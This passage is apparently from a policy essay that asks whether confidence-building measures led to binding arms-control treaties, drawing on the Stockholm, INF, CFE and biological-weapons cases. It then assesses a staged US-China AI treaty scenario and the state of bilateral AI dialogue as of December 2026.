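The same measures can make a binding treaty more feasible and leaders less willing to sign one. Suppose a treaty needs both willing leaders and a working method of verification, and that the two are independent. If the chances are 50% and 40%, the chance of a treaty is 20%. If a hotline and some joint research then raise the chance of a working method to 70% but lower the chance of willing leaders to 30%, the chance of a treaty becomes 21%. The two large effects would nearly cancel, so a historian would see almost no change.

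### Stockholm and the treaties of 1987 and 1990

The best evidence that confidence-building measures can lead to binding limits comes from Europe. In December 1987, fifteen months after the Stockholm agreement on exercises, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and capped artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters.

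Experience with Stockholm's inspections is unlikely to have produced the missile treaty. Talks on these missiles had begun in 1981, but the first inspection of a Soviet exercise took place only in August 1987, about three months before the treaty was ready. Gorbachev had already said in January 1986 that he would accept inspections as part of nuclear disarmament. The missile talks then stalled because he wanted limits on American missile defences in the same deal. He dropped that condition in February 1987, for reasons that had little to do with troop exercises.

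Stockholm may still have weakened resistance to inspections inside the Soviet government. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, went to Stockholm in August 1986 to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. Six weeks later he led the Soviet side in all-night talks on nuclear cuts at the Reykjavik summit. Once the country's top officer had publicly accepted foreign inspectors, other officers would have found it harder to rule them out.

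The Stockholm rules probably helped the treaty on conventional forces more. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had negotiated since 1973 without agreeing on troop cuts in central Europe, partly because they could not agree on how many troops the Pact had there. New talks opened in March 1989 and took only 20 months. They covered the same area as the Stockholm rules, from the Atlantic to the Urals, and by the end both sides had three years' experience of inspections.

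However, Gorbachev had announced in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO, and communist governments fell across eastern Europe during the talks. These changes explain why states wanted limits, though the earlier measures help explain how they could agree on them so quickly.

Older cases also suggest that confidence-building measures and binding agreements can have a shared cause. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis came before both the hotline and the August 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. In another case, negotiations on limiting long-range weapons led to a confidence-building measure, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

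### The biological protocol

Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whose members tried in the 1990s to move from voluntary reporting forms to verification. At a 1991 conference, they expanded the forms and asked experts to study possible checks. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages, with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches.

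The forms had prepared for some of this work, since the draft's declarations covered subjects that states already reported on, such as defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. But in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and company secrets at risk. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

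The forms probably did not cause this failure, because the American objections concerned the protocol itself, but they may have mattered more afterwards. Scher and colleagues note that BWC members rely on conferences every five years to strengthen the convention through non-binding measures, since formal amendments are rare. A government could therefore help improve the forms without addressing whether to accept inspectors. Members did not create a new working group to discuss verification until December 2022. They might not have returned to it sooner without the forms, though, because the United States would still have opposed the protocol.

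### Missiles, space and computer networks

The Hague Code on missile launches has existed since 2002, and the main voluntary measures for space and cyber operations since 2013. None of these measures has led to binding limits.

On space and cyber issues, some governments use voluntary measures instead of treaties. Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban missiles launched from the ground at satellites, and it has since promoted voluntary rules of behaviour. On cyber issues, Russia has long wanted a new treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred voluntary rules and existing law.

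The United States opposed these treaties before it promoted the voluntary measures, so the measures did not cause its opposition, though they may have made refusing a treaty easier. There would probably have been no treaty limits even without the measures, so the lack of limits doesn't show that the measures took their place.

### A plan in six stages

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence until developers can make it safe. An appendix describes how the United States and China could reach such a treaty in stages. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but it is one of the few detailed accounts of how confidence-building measures for AI could lead to limits.

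| Stage | What it adds | What the two governments must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration, limited data on chips, and research on verification | A promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on services such as power grids and hospitals |
| 2 | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures, and notice of large training runs | Telling a rival where the most important systems run and what they can do |
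| 3 | Negotiations on limits, and trials of ways to check how chips are used | Foreign checks on their chips |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | A ban on large training runs and some research |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe | A halt that could last decades |
| 6 | Superintelligence, with safeguards | A shared judgement that it is safe enough |

The first two stages consist mostly of measures that governments could drop without breaking a treaty. The United States and China have taken some measures from each, out of order. They affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024 and agreed on an incident channel in 2026, but they don't exchange data on chips or announce training runs.

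The biggest change comes in the third stage. Yearly disclosures would give negotiators common terms and numbers to start from, and trials could show that a verification method works. Neither would give a government that wants to win the AI race a reason to stop. Scher and colleagues write that each stage would reinforce the next, but that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They expect other states to join once those states understand the risks better. On this view, fear of superintelligence would have to move governments from the second stage to the third, much as Gorbachev's new policy made the European treaties possible.

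The first two stages could still save time if that fear arose. After a serious accident, leaders' willingness to accept limits might last only a few months. Governments that had already agreed on how to count chips could use those months to negotiate the limits themselves.

Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Stockholm rules avoided this weakness. Each country would also run its own monitoring, which would help more with large sites than with hidden ones.

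### The case for limits without waiting

People who want binding limits soon can argue that AI may advance too fast for a gradual approach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months. The conventional forces treaty came 50 months after the Stockholm agreement on confidence-building measures. At the panel's rates, the tasks agents can handle would become between 140 and 5,800 times longer in that time.

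Delay would also weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that took effect after four years would allow models as capable as those that need 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP today. The treaty would restrict research on better algorithms but could not undo progress made before it took effect. Scher and colleagues add that delay gives chips more time to spread and the supply chain more time to widen, which would make monitoring harder.

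On this view, governments don't need to trust each other first, because they would verify compliance with the limits. Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI, describes the dialogue in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty supports the point, since the United States and the Soviet Union still distrusted each other enough to demand detailed inspections.

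Scher and Thiergart say that effective verification methods could encourage states to reach agreements, but most of the methods they examined need years of research. They think inspectors could often make up for the missing technology by visiting data centres. A rapid treaty would therefore depend on inspections, the kind of access that governments are most reluctant to give. A government willing to allow them would already have changed its mind about racing to develop advanced AI.

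### The case against limits

Others would be content if the measures never led to a treaty. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up that lead and some of AI's benefits. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international limits might be unnecessary if the United States could keep its lead through export controls and very strong security.

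On the view that confidence-building measures are valuable even without a binding agreement, a channel that prevents a war over an escaped model has succeeded. Xiao Qian (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Voluntary measures can also outlast treaties. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023, but the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow still exists in a modernised form.

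This position is weakest if competition is the main danger. A hotline can help after an accident, but it doesn't stop companies that fear falling behind from releasing models too early.

IFP takes a position between these two. It warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, and it doesn't recommend limits now. It proposes that governments set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that might cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, governments would encourage it to move people and chips to safety research or to wider use of existing models. IFP also wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data centre and prepare verification measures with China. These preparations would make limits possible without committing either government to them.

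However, a government that opposes limits on AI may refuse measures such as a hotline if it believes that accepting them will lead to a treaty. The US-China channel may have been easier to agree on because neither side presented it as a step toward a treaty.

### Signs of movement towards limits

Outsiders could see the European measures changing before any treaty existed. The rules became more detailed, and governments had to defend their records at regular conferences and decide what to negotiate next. A conference in Madrid set up the Stockholm talks in 1983, and one in Vienna in January 1989 prepared the way for the talks on conventional forces. Inspections had also begun by then. The Hague Code, by contrast, has yearly meetings but still has no inspectors or minimum notice period.

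These signs indicate that the measures are moving toward a treaty, but they don't guarantee one. The biological forms had all four signs in the 1990s, and the protocol still failed.

| Sign | Europe, 1975–90 | Biological forms, 2001–22 | US-China AI measures, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising detail | Lower thresholds and longer notice | Minor changes in 2011 | More topics in American accounts, but no public definition of an incident |
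| Review dates | Conferences that set up new talks | Every five years | No public schedule of regular reviews |
| Work on verification | Inspections from 1987 | No joint negotiations | None announced |
| Link to talks on limits | Yes, from January 1989 | None | None |

The US and China have made some progress on the details of their measures. In his November speech, Bessent said that advances in the technology would require new areas of risk management, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen. But by early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue's November session had taken place. AsiaOne expects the presidents' December meeting in Miami to deal with tariffs and the trade truce.

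Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts the September talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations and plans to follow up through the same process. These consultations are held often, which may give AI officials more chances to meet than a separate dialogue would, but trade negotiators have little reason to turn an alert system into limits on training.

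Officials also have to stay in contact long enough to learn from each other. At the first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. The two governments largely had to start over in 2026.

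Neither government has publicly linked the dialogue to limits. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com. His June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models and ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues report. China has got 29 countries to sign an agreement creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation.

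There are also some signs that the measures are replacing binding agreements. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the September summit as short on breakthroughs, yet Trump called it a success, and Bessent later listed the understanding on military AI among the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip. So far this doesn't seem to have reduced pressure for limits, since OpenAI's leaders proposed limits among companies at the end of November. The two governments were also not discussing a treaty when they agreed to the measures, so there was no negotiation to replace. As of December 2026, the channel therefore looks like a standalone measure.

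The two governments could make the accident-reporting channel more useful for a later treaty without agreeing that they want one. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that he expected negotiators to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner. Officials need such terms to know which accidents to report through the channel. A treaty would need them too, but a government that opposes limits could still agree to them.
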